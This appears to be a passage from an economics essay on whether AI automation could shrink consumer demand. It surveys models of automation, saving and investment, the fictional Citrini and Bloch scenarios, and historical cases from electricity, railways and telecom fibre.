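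Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which output can shrink because people save too little.

### Why firms might automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms would lay off workers even if every firm could predict that the layoffs would lose them customers.

They imagine an industry of N identical firms. A person does a job for a wage w and a machine does it for c, so automating the job saves s = w − c. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

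ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that lays off the worker keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Its rivals bear the rest. Jobs also get harder to automate as a firm goes on. When it has automated a fraction a of its jobs, fitting a machine into the next one costs k × a. The firm stops when the saving no longer exceeds its own costs:

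s = ℓ/N + k × a, so a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at a = (s − ℓ) / k. The difference between the two rates is ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k, which grows with the number of firms. A monopolist would choose the joint rate, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

In the paper's illustration, a machine costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the industry, and a laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay. With a wage of $100, automating a job saves a firm $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35. If there are very many firms, each ignores almost all of the $35, so they automate twice as many jobs as they would if they decided jointly. If k is $100, they automate 70% of jobs instead of 35%.

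At 35% automation, each firm would gain $6.13 per original job. At 70%, it would save $49 per original job but lose $24.50 in sales and spend $24.50 on integration, so it would gain nothing. A firm that held back alone would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. An agreement to hold back would therefore fail unless someone could enforce it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct this. With seven firms, the tax would be $30, the part of the $35 loss that falls on rivals. A universal basic income would support sales, but it would not change the saving or the lost sales from the next layoff, so firms would automate just as much. Insurance that replaced lost wages would help more, because it would reduce the sales lost from each layoff.

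The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales when money moves from wages to profits. In an extension, owners spend a fraction h of their profits in the industry. Each of the N firms then behaves as if there were N × (1 − h) + h firms. With seven firms and h at one half, that number is four, and firms automate 61% of jobs instead of 65%. The joint optimum is still 35%. With very many firms, the owners' spending has almost no effect on the decision to automate.

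Owners' spending has a large effect on total demand, though. In the same example, owners who spend half of each $70 saving put back into the industry the $35 that the laid-off worker had stopped spending. Leaving integration costs aside, automation then no longer reduces consumer spending on the industry's products, although the firms still automate more than is good for their joint profits.

Production doesn't fall even in the basic model, because each job yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and the price drops until customers buy everything. In Imas's model, by contrast, the price doesn't clear the market and machines stand idle. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, as they acknowledge when they consider more productive AI.

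They also argue that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers would cut their spending in other industries too. But owners may spend or invest their profits in other industries, so the model could either understate or overstate the problem. As a test, they suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs. Writing in March 2026, they thought layoffs had not yet been large or fast enough for this pattern to appear.

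### A dollar of AI wealth and 1.6 cents of spending

How much owners spend matters in both models. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, put a very low figure on it, about 1.6 cents of consumption for each dollar of AI gains. The calculation combines two sets of US figures. The wealthiest 10% of households hold 87.4% of company shares and mutual funds. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that households in the top fifth by income consume 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and other households 7.5 cents. Bayraktar treats the wealthiest tenth as if they were the top fifth by income:

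0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 ≈ 1.6 cents

This is the consumption from a dollar of wealth, such as a rise in the value of shares, rather than from a dollar of profit. Suppose investors value a company at 20 times its annual profit. An extra dollar of lasting annual profit would then add $20 to its owners' wealth and about 33 cents to consumption. That is more than the 20 cents in Imas's example, so Bayraktar's figure doesn't show that Imas was too optimistic about owners' spending.

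Bayraktar then asks whether AI is currently adding to spending in the United States or reducing it. He adds 0.5 cents of wider wage gains to the 1.6 cents and subtracts 2.5 cents of lost wages among exposed workers, which gives a slightly negative total. But he chose both wage figures as inputs for a sensitivity test, so the calculation doesn't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. Raising the wider gains from 0.5 to 0.86 cents would make the total zero.

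His main model has no shortage of demand in Imas's sense, because prices adjust and household savings become productive capital, but automation can still make people poorer. In a pessimistic case, AI makes old equipment obsolete and pushes workers into less skilled jobs, and total consumption ends up 51% lower than without automation. In an optimistic case, with larger productivity gains and less obsolescence, total consumption ends up 18% higher, though low-skilled households with little wealth still consume about 17% less.

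### The Citrini scenario

A fictional memo by Citrini Research, written with the investor Alap Shah, brought the idea of a collapse in spending to a much wider audience in February 2026. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, firms lay off workers, sales weaken, and the firms buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. The memo describes this as a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

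In a fictional scenario described in Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its 2026 high. Software companies default on their loans, and banks begin to worry about the mortgages of well-paid professionals. Actual share prices fell in the week the self-published memo containing the scenario came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by such a work of fiction.

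In a television interview two days after publication, Shah himself called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to slow this process, as Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported. He also described a scenario in which firms cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months.

Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts a similar spiral into equations. In its model, the labour share falls as firms adopt AI, and falls further when weak sales push firms to cut costs. It recovers to the extent that AI creates new kinds of work for people. If AI's capabilities grow by 5% a year, the labour share declines slowly. If they grow by 20% a year and governments do nothing, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years.

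Chen compares this with the 5% fall in US consumption during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The comparison is misleading because the earlier fall took about 18 months, while the simulated one is the total over ten years. A 10% loss over a decade would be serious, but households and governments would have much longer to respond.

Chen also ran the simulation 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the median run, new work made up for the jobs lost, but in about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose, so it is not an estimate of the probability of a crisis. Chen describes the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast.

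Chen assumes that people consume 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of profits, which makes the spiral stronger than the evidence suggests. The model requires the two shares to add up to one for mathematical convenience, but Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for profits. If 10% of national income moved from wages to profits, consumption would fall by 7% of national income on Chen's figures, but by 5% if owners consumed 35 cents of each dollar of profits.

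Chen argues that the spiral runs out of control once AI improves fast enough, but the short proof in the main text doesn't establish this. Its condition for stability becomes easier to meet as AI replaces labour more readily, whereas it would have to become harder to meet for Chen's conclusion to follow.

The paper is more useful on how job losses could spread to lenders. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. That chance rises to about 18% if their income falls by 20%, and to about 40% if it falls by 30%. The best-paid fifth of US earners account for 47% to 65% of the country's consumer spending, so financial trouble among well-paid office workers would have an effect out of proportion to their number. Chen notes that a national mortgage crisis would also require the income losses to last,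 to hit many borrowers at once, and to leave lenders unable to renegotiate the loans.

### Whether prices would rescue spending

Many economists and investors thought the Citrini memo was wrong. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a one-word answer, "No", in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do).

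Cowen argues that rapid progress would give people remarkable new things to buy, so they would not want to hold on to their money. Falling prices would make their savings worth more, which economists call the Pigou effect. If prices fell by 30%, $10,000 in the bank would buy what about $14,300 used to buy. He also argues that AI companies could earn billions only if someone bought what they produced, which would require prices to have fallen far enough for most people to buy a good deal.

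This is a strong objection to the idea that AI revenue could soar while total spending collapses. It gives weaker support to the claim that most people could afford the goods, because AI companies could earn their billions from other companies and rich households, as in the robot economy of the previous section. Cowen himself says Say's law would hold whether or not anyone likes the resulting distribution of income.

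The Pigou effect also works in reverse for people in debt. If prices fall 30%, a $200,000 mortgage is still $200,000, but repaying it takes as many goods as repaying about $286,000 did before. A household whose wages had fallen along with prices would struggle to pay.

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) starts from Citrini's premise but reaches the opposite outcome. In this scenario, AI agents find cheaper insurance, tax advice and travel, which saves a typical household $4,000 to $7,000 a year. People who lose their jobs use AI to start businesses at very low cost. Unemployment peaks at 5.8% in February 2027 and falls to 3.1% by June 2028. Both Bloch's and Citrini's figures are fictional, but Bloch accounts for a response that Citrini's memo leaves out. When a company loses a fee, its customer keeps the money and can spend it on something else.

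Bloch calculates that lower commissions would save US home buyers $42 billion a year. Estate agents would lose the same amount in income, so total spending would rise only if buyers spent more of the money than the agents would have. The agents' time would, however, be free for other work.

The memo's own premises imply other adjustments. AI agents that can find the cheapest supplier of anything can also find the cheapest supplier of AI, so AI companies could not keep most of the savings for long. Office workers who lost their jobs would compete for other work, which would push down wages in those jobs but also the prices of what they produce. Suddenly replacing millions of people would also run into a shortage of computing power, which would make AI more expensive for a while and slow the layoffs.

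### Interest rates, speed and transfers

Bloch's story leaves out a problem that falling prices would create for central banks. Services in the story become 8% to 12% cheaper each year and make up 70% of consumer spending, so if other prices stayed the same, the average price level would fall by about 7% a year. Cash earning no interest would then buy about 7% more each year, and a firm that borrowed at zero interest would have to repay dollars that were harder to earn. Interest rates would hit the floor in Imas's second model when borrowing was already expensive in real terms.

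Cowen expects the Federal Reserve to deal with this by creating money, which other people would be eager to invest, partly in AI. He says that a liquidity trap, in which extra money fails to raise spending because people hold on to it, requires miserable investment prospects. Imas answers that prospects could be miserable, however good the machines were, if workers had no income and owners already had what they wanted. So the floor on interest rates matters mainly if owners' wants can be satiated. If owners keep finding new things to want, firms have a reason to borrow, and the central bank can still raise spending by creating money.

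Satiation is less likely over decades than over a few years, because people need time to invent new products and get used to wanting them. New jobs also take time to create, so the outcomes in these scenarios depend heavily on how fast jobs are lost. Citrini and Bloch begin with similar layoffs at the end of 2026 but reach opposite results, largely because Bloch's workers are earning again within about nine months, before many of them default on their mortgages.

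Transfers can work much faster than either. In 2020 the US government sent money to most households within weeks. Production had fallen during the pandemic, so part of the extra spending pushed up prices. But in an economy like Imas's, with half its capacity idle, firms could meet the extra demand by switching machines back on. Transfers also help in Chen's simulations, where AI capabilities growing by 20% a year push the labour share towards zero unless a large transfer programme starts within six months, which keeps it above 40%.

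The size of the necessary transfers depends on the other assumptions. If the labour share fell to 5% and baseline consumption rose only to 40, restoring output in Imas's example would require transfers of 52% of national income every year, much more than an emergency payment. If baseline consumption rose to 57, the transfers would be about 28%. Governments in rich countries already tax and spend on this scale, but much of their revenue comes from wages, so they would have to collect far more of it from the owners of the machines.

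## Models in which an automated economy must finance itself

Owners who save most of their income cause the slump in Imas's model, but their savings could also pay for new machines. On his figures, moving $10 of income from workers to owners shifts $7 from consumption to saving. The extra saving is harmful if firms have run out of worthwhile investments, but useful if they have plenty and can't raise the money for them.

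Imas treats a shortage of saving as a separate way for automation to shrink an economy. If workers do most of the saving and automation lowers their wages, nobody can afford to replace the machines. The same owners can't cause both this shortage of machines and a slump in spending at once, because they would have to save too little for the first and too much for the second.

### Workers who compete with old code

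In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) worked out how such a shortage could develop. People in their model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work in the first, retire in the second and leave nothing to their children. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model because one generation is working while the previous one is retired.

The economy produces goods, which require machines and code, and personal services, which only people can provide. Code means software and any other instructions that machines follow. Workers either write code or provide services. If A is the stock of code and δ is the share of it that remains useful a generation later, then:

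Aₜ = δ × Aₜ₋₁ + new code

When δ is zero, each generation has to write all its code from scratch. When δ is 0.7, 30 coders can maintain a stock of code that used to take 100. The other 70 are in effect competing with code that earlier generations wrote.

A rise in δ means code lasts longer and sells for more, which starts a boom. Coders' wages rise, and people leave service jobs to write code. As the stock of code grows, new code becomes less valuable and the coders move back to services. The price of services then falls, and wages fall in both jobs.

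Lower wages mean fewer machines. Only the young save, and their savings have to buy all the machines and all the surviving code that the economy will use in the next period:

share saved × wages = machines + surviving code

In the main simulation, δ rises from 0 to 0.7 and the young save 20% of their wages. National income climbs to 7.8% above its starting level after one period, then falls to 4.2% below it. Real wages rise by 7.6% at first but end 24.8% below where they started. The economy has over 50% more code than at the start, but 65% less capital. People who are young when the boom begins are 14.2% better off over their lives, while those born much later are 16.5% worse off.

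Capital falls much further than wages for two reasons. First, the wages of later generations buy 43% fewer goods, including machines, although they still buy plenty of cheap personal services. Second, people now put some of their savings into code instead of machines. For every $100 of wages before the change, the young saved $20 and put it all into machines. Their successors earn about $57, measured in goods, and save about $11, of which roughly $4 goes into code and $7 into machines.

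This decline takes generations, so it has little to do with the sudden slump in the Citrini memo. The simulation also assumes very durable code. A δ of 0.7 means code loses only about 1% of its usefulness a year, whereas US tax rules give licensed software a useful life of three years.

### Who does the saving

The outcome reverses if the young save 85% of their wages instead of 20%.

| Change from the starting level | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
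|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Real wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital in the long run | about −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

Saving 85% of wages is unrealistic, but the comparison helps show what causes the decline. The return on machines more than doubles in the low-saving case, but this doesn't attract more investment because the young save a fixed share of their wages and the retired spend everything they own before they die. Benzell and colleagues say that households that cared about their descendants would save more in response to the higher return, which would prevent the decline.

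Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* defends the assumption that generations are selfish. He sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care widely about the next generation, and points to the debts and environmental damage that older people leave behind. But he also expects that people who own a great deal of code may be unable to spend all their wealth in their lifetimes, and will move it abroad for their heirs. That would be saving, and money held abroad can still buy machines. Companies can also reinvest their profits without waiting for young workers to buy their shares.

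The result therefore applies best to an economy where pensioners living off their capital own most of the machines. The wealthiest tenth of households own most US shares, which looks more like the economy Imas worries about.

The capital stock could also fall for reasons other than low saving by retirees. In an adverse scenario in Bayraktar's model, firms automate because it is profitable, yet capital ends up 20% lower, partly because equipment becomes obsolete faster. In related work on robots, Sachs and Benzell found that the size of the technical advance can matter too, since in some cases a small improvement makes later generations poorer while a large one makes them richer.

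### When owners' savings are enough

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, asked when automation can continue without workers' savings. They divide national income among human labour, ordinary capital and "artificial labour", which means AI and robots that do human work but that investors can buy and expand like other equipment. Each kind of income has its own saving rate, σ. "Breakaway" occurs when:

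σ_K × capital income + σ_Λ × artificial-labour income ≥ upkeep + cost of automating further

Upkeep covers replacing worn-out machines and AI systems. The condition is stricter than self-funding because it counts only the income that owners save. If an AI company covered all its costs but paid its profits to shareholders who spent them, it would add nothing to the left-hand side.

In this hypothetical economy, owners save half of their income and workers save a tenth. Upkeep and further automation cost $25 a year.

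| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from ordinary capital | $30 | $30 |
| Income from artificial labour | $14 | $21 |
| Income from human labour | $56 | $49 |
| Owners' saving | $22.00 | $25.50 |
| Workers' saving | $5.60 | $4.90 |

Before the change, owners are $3 short of the $25 and need some of the workers' savings. Afterwards they can pay all of it, although workers still earn almost half of national income. Even if the extra automation were slightly inefficient and total income fell to $99, owners would save about $25.25, which would still be enough. Edhan and Hellman prove a general version of this result, that automation can become better able to finance itself while reducing output.

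An economy short of breakaway can keep automating as long as workers' savings fill the gap. But automation reduces the wages those savings come from. If owners in the example saved 20% and workers 30%, total saving would drop from $25.60 to $24.90 and automation would stall. This happens only because workers save a larger share of their income than owners do. In *Robots Are Us*, the extreme case, the owners are retirees who save nothing, so breakaway is impossible however good the machines are.

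An economy can also lose breakaway after reaching it. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of them as when they do half. To keep breakaway, each advance has to raise owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the investment required. Edhan and Hellman allow automation to slow as it nears completion, which would limit the rise in costs.

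Adding artificial labour raises the total income of human workers if firms find it hard enough to replace one with the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap the two when their relative costs change. Human labour income rises if this elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. With an α of 30%, the threshold is about 3.3.

In this theory, the modeller chooses fixed saving rates, so the condition shows how much owners would have to save but does not show whether they would do so.

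### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models in which machines can reproduce themselves, though whether they can is partly an engineering question. At present, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most one, so adding machines without adding workers or making them more productive brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI pushes the elasticity above one, machines can drive growth by themselves.

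The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which a machine can do anything a worker can. Let A be the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year, K the number of machines, s the share of output that people save and d the share of machines that wear out:

change in K = s × A × K − d × K

The stock grows at the rate s × A − d. In the earlier example of 100 robots, A is 0.3 and d is 0.1, so the stock shrinks if the owners save less than a third of output, even though the robots can copy themselves.

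Only the industries that make capital goods need this ability. The number of machines could grow without workers even while restaurants and hospitals still depended on people, though consumption would then grow more slowly than the number of machines.

Trammell and Korinek also describe how self-replication could arrive without any improvement in robots. Ordinary technical progress raises wages and the amount of equipment each worker uses, until firms gain more from buying robots than from buying more equipment for their workers. If equipment earns a third of income, this happens once each worker's equipment costs more than half as much as a robot that can do one worker's job.

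Land and raw materials would slow the process, but perhaps not by much. If 5% of income goes to them and the rest to machines, technical progress of 1% a year would support long-run growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital's share is 33%.

The saving rate could rise or fall as returns rise. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions, if A keeps growing, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. The exception is an economy in which people's willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer.

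### Saving that always becomes investment

In the equation above, s × A × K is both what people save and what they invest. Whatever they don't consume becomes machines, and no firm has to decide whether to invest based on the customers it expects. The problem Keynes described, in which people try to save more than firms want to invest and output falls, therefore cannot arise.

In *Robots Are Us*, too, buyers take everything the economy produces in every period. Later generations are poor because they have few machines to work with, and no machine stands idle for lack of customers. The paper nevertheless calls its result a reversal of Say's law, and Kotlikoff asks what happens when nobody can afford what robots produce. Edhan and Hellman likewise compare owners' savings with the cost of investment, without asking whether anyone will buy what the investment produces.

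*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) leaves out even the decision to save, and nobody in its model has to pay for data centres or find customers for them. It assumes that computing power grows without limit and that AI can eventually use it to do any job. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

These simplifications are reasonable for studying what is possible over several decades, since prices, interest rates and products have time to adjust. But the models can't settle the argument between Ford and Hanson, because they assume that whatever is produced will be used.

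### Investments that wait for each other

Even an economy that could fund itself once built may never get started. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan suggested that many industries might all be profitable if built at the same time, although none could break even alone. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny turned this into a formal model in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989).

A firm's profits become someone's income and so add to demand for other firms' products, but this effect alone can't create the deadlock, because a firm that lost money by investing alone would reduce incomes and make investment less attractive to other firms. The deadlock arises only if a firm's investment helps other firms even when the firm itself loses money. Murphy and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. A factory that pays high wages creates customers for other factories. A firm that invests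 now to produce cheaply later shifts income into the future, when other new factories will need buyers. Firms that use the same railway share its fixed cost.

Automation weakens the effect of wages, since a factory run by machines pays little in wages, but shared infrastructure matters at least as much as before. Suppose one company could build a power station and another a data centre. Each would cost $100, last one year and need to bring in $110 to give its investors a 10% return.

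The power station could earn $70 from local households. The data centre could sell $180 of computing but would spend $110 on diesel generators, which also leaves $70. If both existed, the data centre could buy its electricity from the power station for $60 and keep $120. The power station would spend $10 on extra fuel, so its earnings would also rise to $120.

| What is built | Power station earns | Data centre earns | Left after paying investors |
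|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Power station only | $70 | – | −$40 |
| Data centre only | – | $70 | −$40 |
| Both | $120 | $120 | $20 |

Building both is worthwhile because cheap power replaces expensive diesel, so the companies gain more than the money they pay each other. But a company deciding alone would invest only if it thought the other was at least 80% likely to build. If both have doubts, neither builds, and the outcome appears to justify their doubts.

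### Whether outside investors can break the deadlock

Two companies can easily solve this problem by signing a long-term contract for electricity, or one investor can put up the $200 and own both plants. Contracts become harder to arrange when hundreds of chipmakers, power companies and robot builders depend on one another. Investors might still fund them all separately if each expected the others to do the same, and their optimism would then be justified.

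The investor who funds both plants still depends on customers outside them. If buyers of computing spent only $126, 30% less than expected, the data centre would have $66 left after paying for electricity. Together the plants would earn $186, and an investor who had borrowed the $200 at 10% would lose $34.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny made a similar point about outside customers in a companion paper. A farming or export boom can start industrialisation by enlarging the home market, but they argue that the income has to reach enough people that it is spent on mass-produced goods as well as luxuries.

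Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a harder case, in which investors can start the process only by being too optimistic. Owners in his model save a larger share of their income as they get richer, which lowers the interest rate:

R = ρ / (1 + θ × W)

R is the long-run interest rate, W is the owners' wealth, θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth, and ρ is what the interest rate would be without that wish. If ρ is 6%, the interest rate is 4% in a poorer economy where θ × W is 0.5, and 2% in a richer one where θ × W is 2. A machine that costs $100 and loses a tenth of its value each year must therefore bring in $14 a year in the poorer economy but only $12 in the richer one. If AI machines bring in $13, investors in the poorer economy won't buy them, while investors in the richer one will want more until power or data runs short.

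The richer economy can sustain itself, but investors with accurate expectations would never build it from the poorer starting point. In the big-push example, by contrast, each company could correctly expect the other to build.

In Caballero's model, investors begin by overestimating what AI capital will earn, so share prices rise and firms build it quickly. Disappointing results then lower their estimate. If firms have built enough AI capital by then, share prices fall but the economy stays rich. Otherwise, investment collapses and the economy shrinks back to where it started.

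The owners bear most of the risk. They cut their consumption to pay for the boom, and they buy at prices that later fall. Workers in the model own no assets, so they have no savings to lose, though real workers with pension funds would share some of the owners' losses. If the boom succeeds, workers' wages rise even though their share of income falls.

One answer to the circularity objection is that investors can draw on their existing wealth, but they have to stay optimistic until firms have built enough. Chips that wear out in a few years make that harder, because firms have to spend part of each year's investment replacing what they built early in the boom.

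## How long earlier technologies took to find their buyers

Investors have often paid for a technology before it had enough customers. Electricity, railway and telephone companies all built capacity that stood idle at first. Customers came eventually, but many of the investors lost their money.

### Selling electricity in Chicago

In 1892 Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company, which had fewer than 5,000 customers. *The Electric City* (Platt, 1991) describes how he found more customers.

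A power company can't store electricity cheaply, so it needs enough generators for its busiest hour. In Chicago, demand peaked between 4 and 8 p.m., when people needed light, and many of the generators stood idle for the rest of the day. Interest on the bonds that paid for the equipment made up about 70% of the company's expenses, and the company owed it whether or not the generators ran.

Suppose such a company spends $100 to supply 100 units of electricity, with $70 going to interest and $30 to coal and other running costs. Supplying another 50 units at quiet times costs only $15 more. The average cost of a unit falls from $1 to 77 cents, and the company gains from any extra unit it sells at those times for more than 30 cents. Insull could therefore offer very low prices to people who would use power during the day or late at night.

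He adopted a meter that recorded each customer's peak use as well as total use. From 1898 customers paid a high rate until they had paid their share of the equipment's cost, and a much lower rate after that. The average household's price fell from 19.5 to 13.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company also installed six lighting outlets in a home for free and let the owner pay for further wiring in instalments. Landlords got 5% off their hall lighting for each tenant they signed up.

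The largest new customers were streetcar and elevated railway companies, which Insull began to sign up in 1902. By 1909 they used almost twice as much electricity as all his other light and power customers combined, and the city's electricity use had grown more than 20-fold in ten years. Households adopted electricity more slowly. In 1909, 30 years after Edison's light bulb, Insull had 50,000 residential customers in a city of about 2.2 million people.

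Insull's success shows that a supplier can build demand, but he had two advantages. He already needed most of the generators for the evening peak, so supplying daytime customers cost him little extra. His customers could also pay from income that didn't depend on him, such as wages and streetcar fares. The instalment plan was a small-scale form of vendor financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer, who uses the money to buy from the seller.

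Investors lost money later, and for a different reason. Insull had put his utilities under a pyramid of holding companies and sold shares in it to the public, including many of his own electricity customers. The pyramid collapsed in 1932, during the Depression. Time's *Death of an Era* put the losses at $750 million, mostly borne by small investors. According to American Heritage's *Not-so-bad Apple?* (2025), ordinary shareholders lost everything, but bondholders fared well and most of the utilities survived. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) recounts how the collapse led to the New Deal's regulation of the industry.

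### Factories that needed a new layout

Factories took longer than streetcars to make good use of electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) looked to electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, which puzzled economists in the late 1980s. In 1900, about 20 years after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories (David's figures, repeated in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Only 3% of homes had electric light.

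A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The heaviest machines had to stand closest to the engine, even if that did not suit the order of the work, and the building had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept many of the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

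The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the others. David and Wright report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

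The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one candidate, and higher wages were another. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the improvement to electricity and higher wages together, so electricity alone might have produced a smaller one.

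### Railways

During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, investors typically paid a deposit of about a tenth of a share's price and promised to pay the rest when construction required it. Between 1845 and 1847 Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new line. Companies never built about a third of it, but the network still grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850.

Passenger numbers more than doubled over those six years, but the length of track tripled, so each mile earned less. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and many shareholders had to keep paying for shares that were already worth less than the price they had promised to pay. By 1870 the railways carried more than 300 million passengers a year, but that demand came too late for many of the original investors.

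In the American West, railway companies laid track across land with few settlers. The Union Pacific and Central Pacific, whose lines met in Utah in 1869, received public land and loans of government bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000 a mile. Several western railways advertised in Europe for farmers, sold them land beside the track and then carried their grain. This resembled Insull's method, except that the railways had to find customers as well as persuade them to buy.

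Railways took a long time to find their buyers, and some companies ran out of money first. The bank financing the Northern Pacific failed in 1873, before the line was finished. After another financial panic in 1893, companies owning about a quarter of US track were in receivership. Trains generally kept running while the courts and creditors reorganised the companies.

The economic historian Albert Fishlow argued in the 1960s that railways built in the American Midwest in the 1850s had mostly gone first to places that farmers had already settled. A railway built far ahead of demand should earn low profits at first and higher ones as customers arrive, but many of these lines made good profits early. Some farmers had moved in because they expected a railway. A railway map can therefore make it look as if supply created demand, when railway companies and farmers were anticipating each other.

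### Telephone companies and unused fibre

In the late 1990s, telephone companies buried far more optical fibre than they could use. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than 12-fold growth a year. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over four years, the first rate would multiply traffic about 25,000 times and the second 16 times. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By most estimates, US companies were using less than a tenth of their long-distance fibre in 2002.

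Share and bond buyers provided much of the money, but equipment makers lent too. In 1998 Lucent, a large US manufacturer, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that connected offices to telephone and internet services by radio. Winstar used the loans to buy equipment and services from Lucent. It went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent around $700 million.

Chicago homeowners could repay Insull out of their wages, but Winstar could repay Lucent only by finding enough customers or borrowing from someone else. Lucent's loans therefore increased its sales without increasing the number of offices that wanted Winstar's service. Present-day deals between AI companies and their suppliers may have the same weakness.

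Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. WorldCom, a larger telephone company, also failed in 2002, after an accounting fraud. Demand for network capacity kept growing, and online video used a great deal of it later in the decade. Companies that had bought networks cheaply could make money at prices that would have bankrupted the companies that built them.

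The economist Carlota Perez sees a general pattern in such episodes. Investors overbuild during an "installation" phase that often ends in a crash, and businesses learn to use the technology profitably during the "deployment" phase that follows. Rowe's *Technological Revolutions, Fast and Slow* places the canal, railway and dot-com booms in the first phase. Electricity in Chicago fits the pattern less well. Sales there grew for about 40 years before Insull's holding companies collapsed, so a technology can find customers without a crash first.

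Railway track and buried fibre also last for decades, so new owners could wait for traffic. New owners of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years can't wait as long.

### Why adopters waited

Many factory owners kept their steam engines because the engines still worked. Suppose a steam plant costs $30 a year to run, and an electric plant would cost $35 a year, $20 to run and $15 to buy. The owner of a working steam plant would keep it. Someone building a new factory would have to buy a plant either way, so if a new steam plant also cost $15 a year to buy, its total would be $45 and the builder would choose electricity. Because both choices make financial sense, the old technology disappears only as fast as the old plants wear out.

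Many large buildings in central Chicago generated their own electricity because they needed boilers for heating anyway, so Insull set up a company to sell them steam heat through underground pipes. The company was also willing to buy their old boilers. Owners in Chicago still installed about 900 new private plants between 1898 and 1910, but the yearly number fell from 121 in 1900 to 17 in 1910.

New equipment also needs other investment around it. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and mechanics. Electric factories needed architects and engineers who knew how to design them, and David noted that these people had to learn by working out the details for many kinds of factory in many places. Robin Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades for this kind of reason, and expects the same of AI. (GPT here stands for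 "general-purpose technology", one that many industries can use.)

Platt writes that even well-off families in Chicago often used electric light only in the parlour when they had guests, then went back to gas. Electricity was expensive, and more people signed up when Insull cut the price and the cost of wiring, so at least part of what looks like attachment to old habits was thrift.

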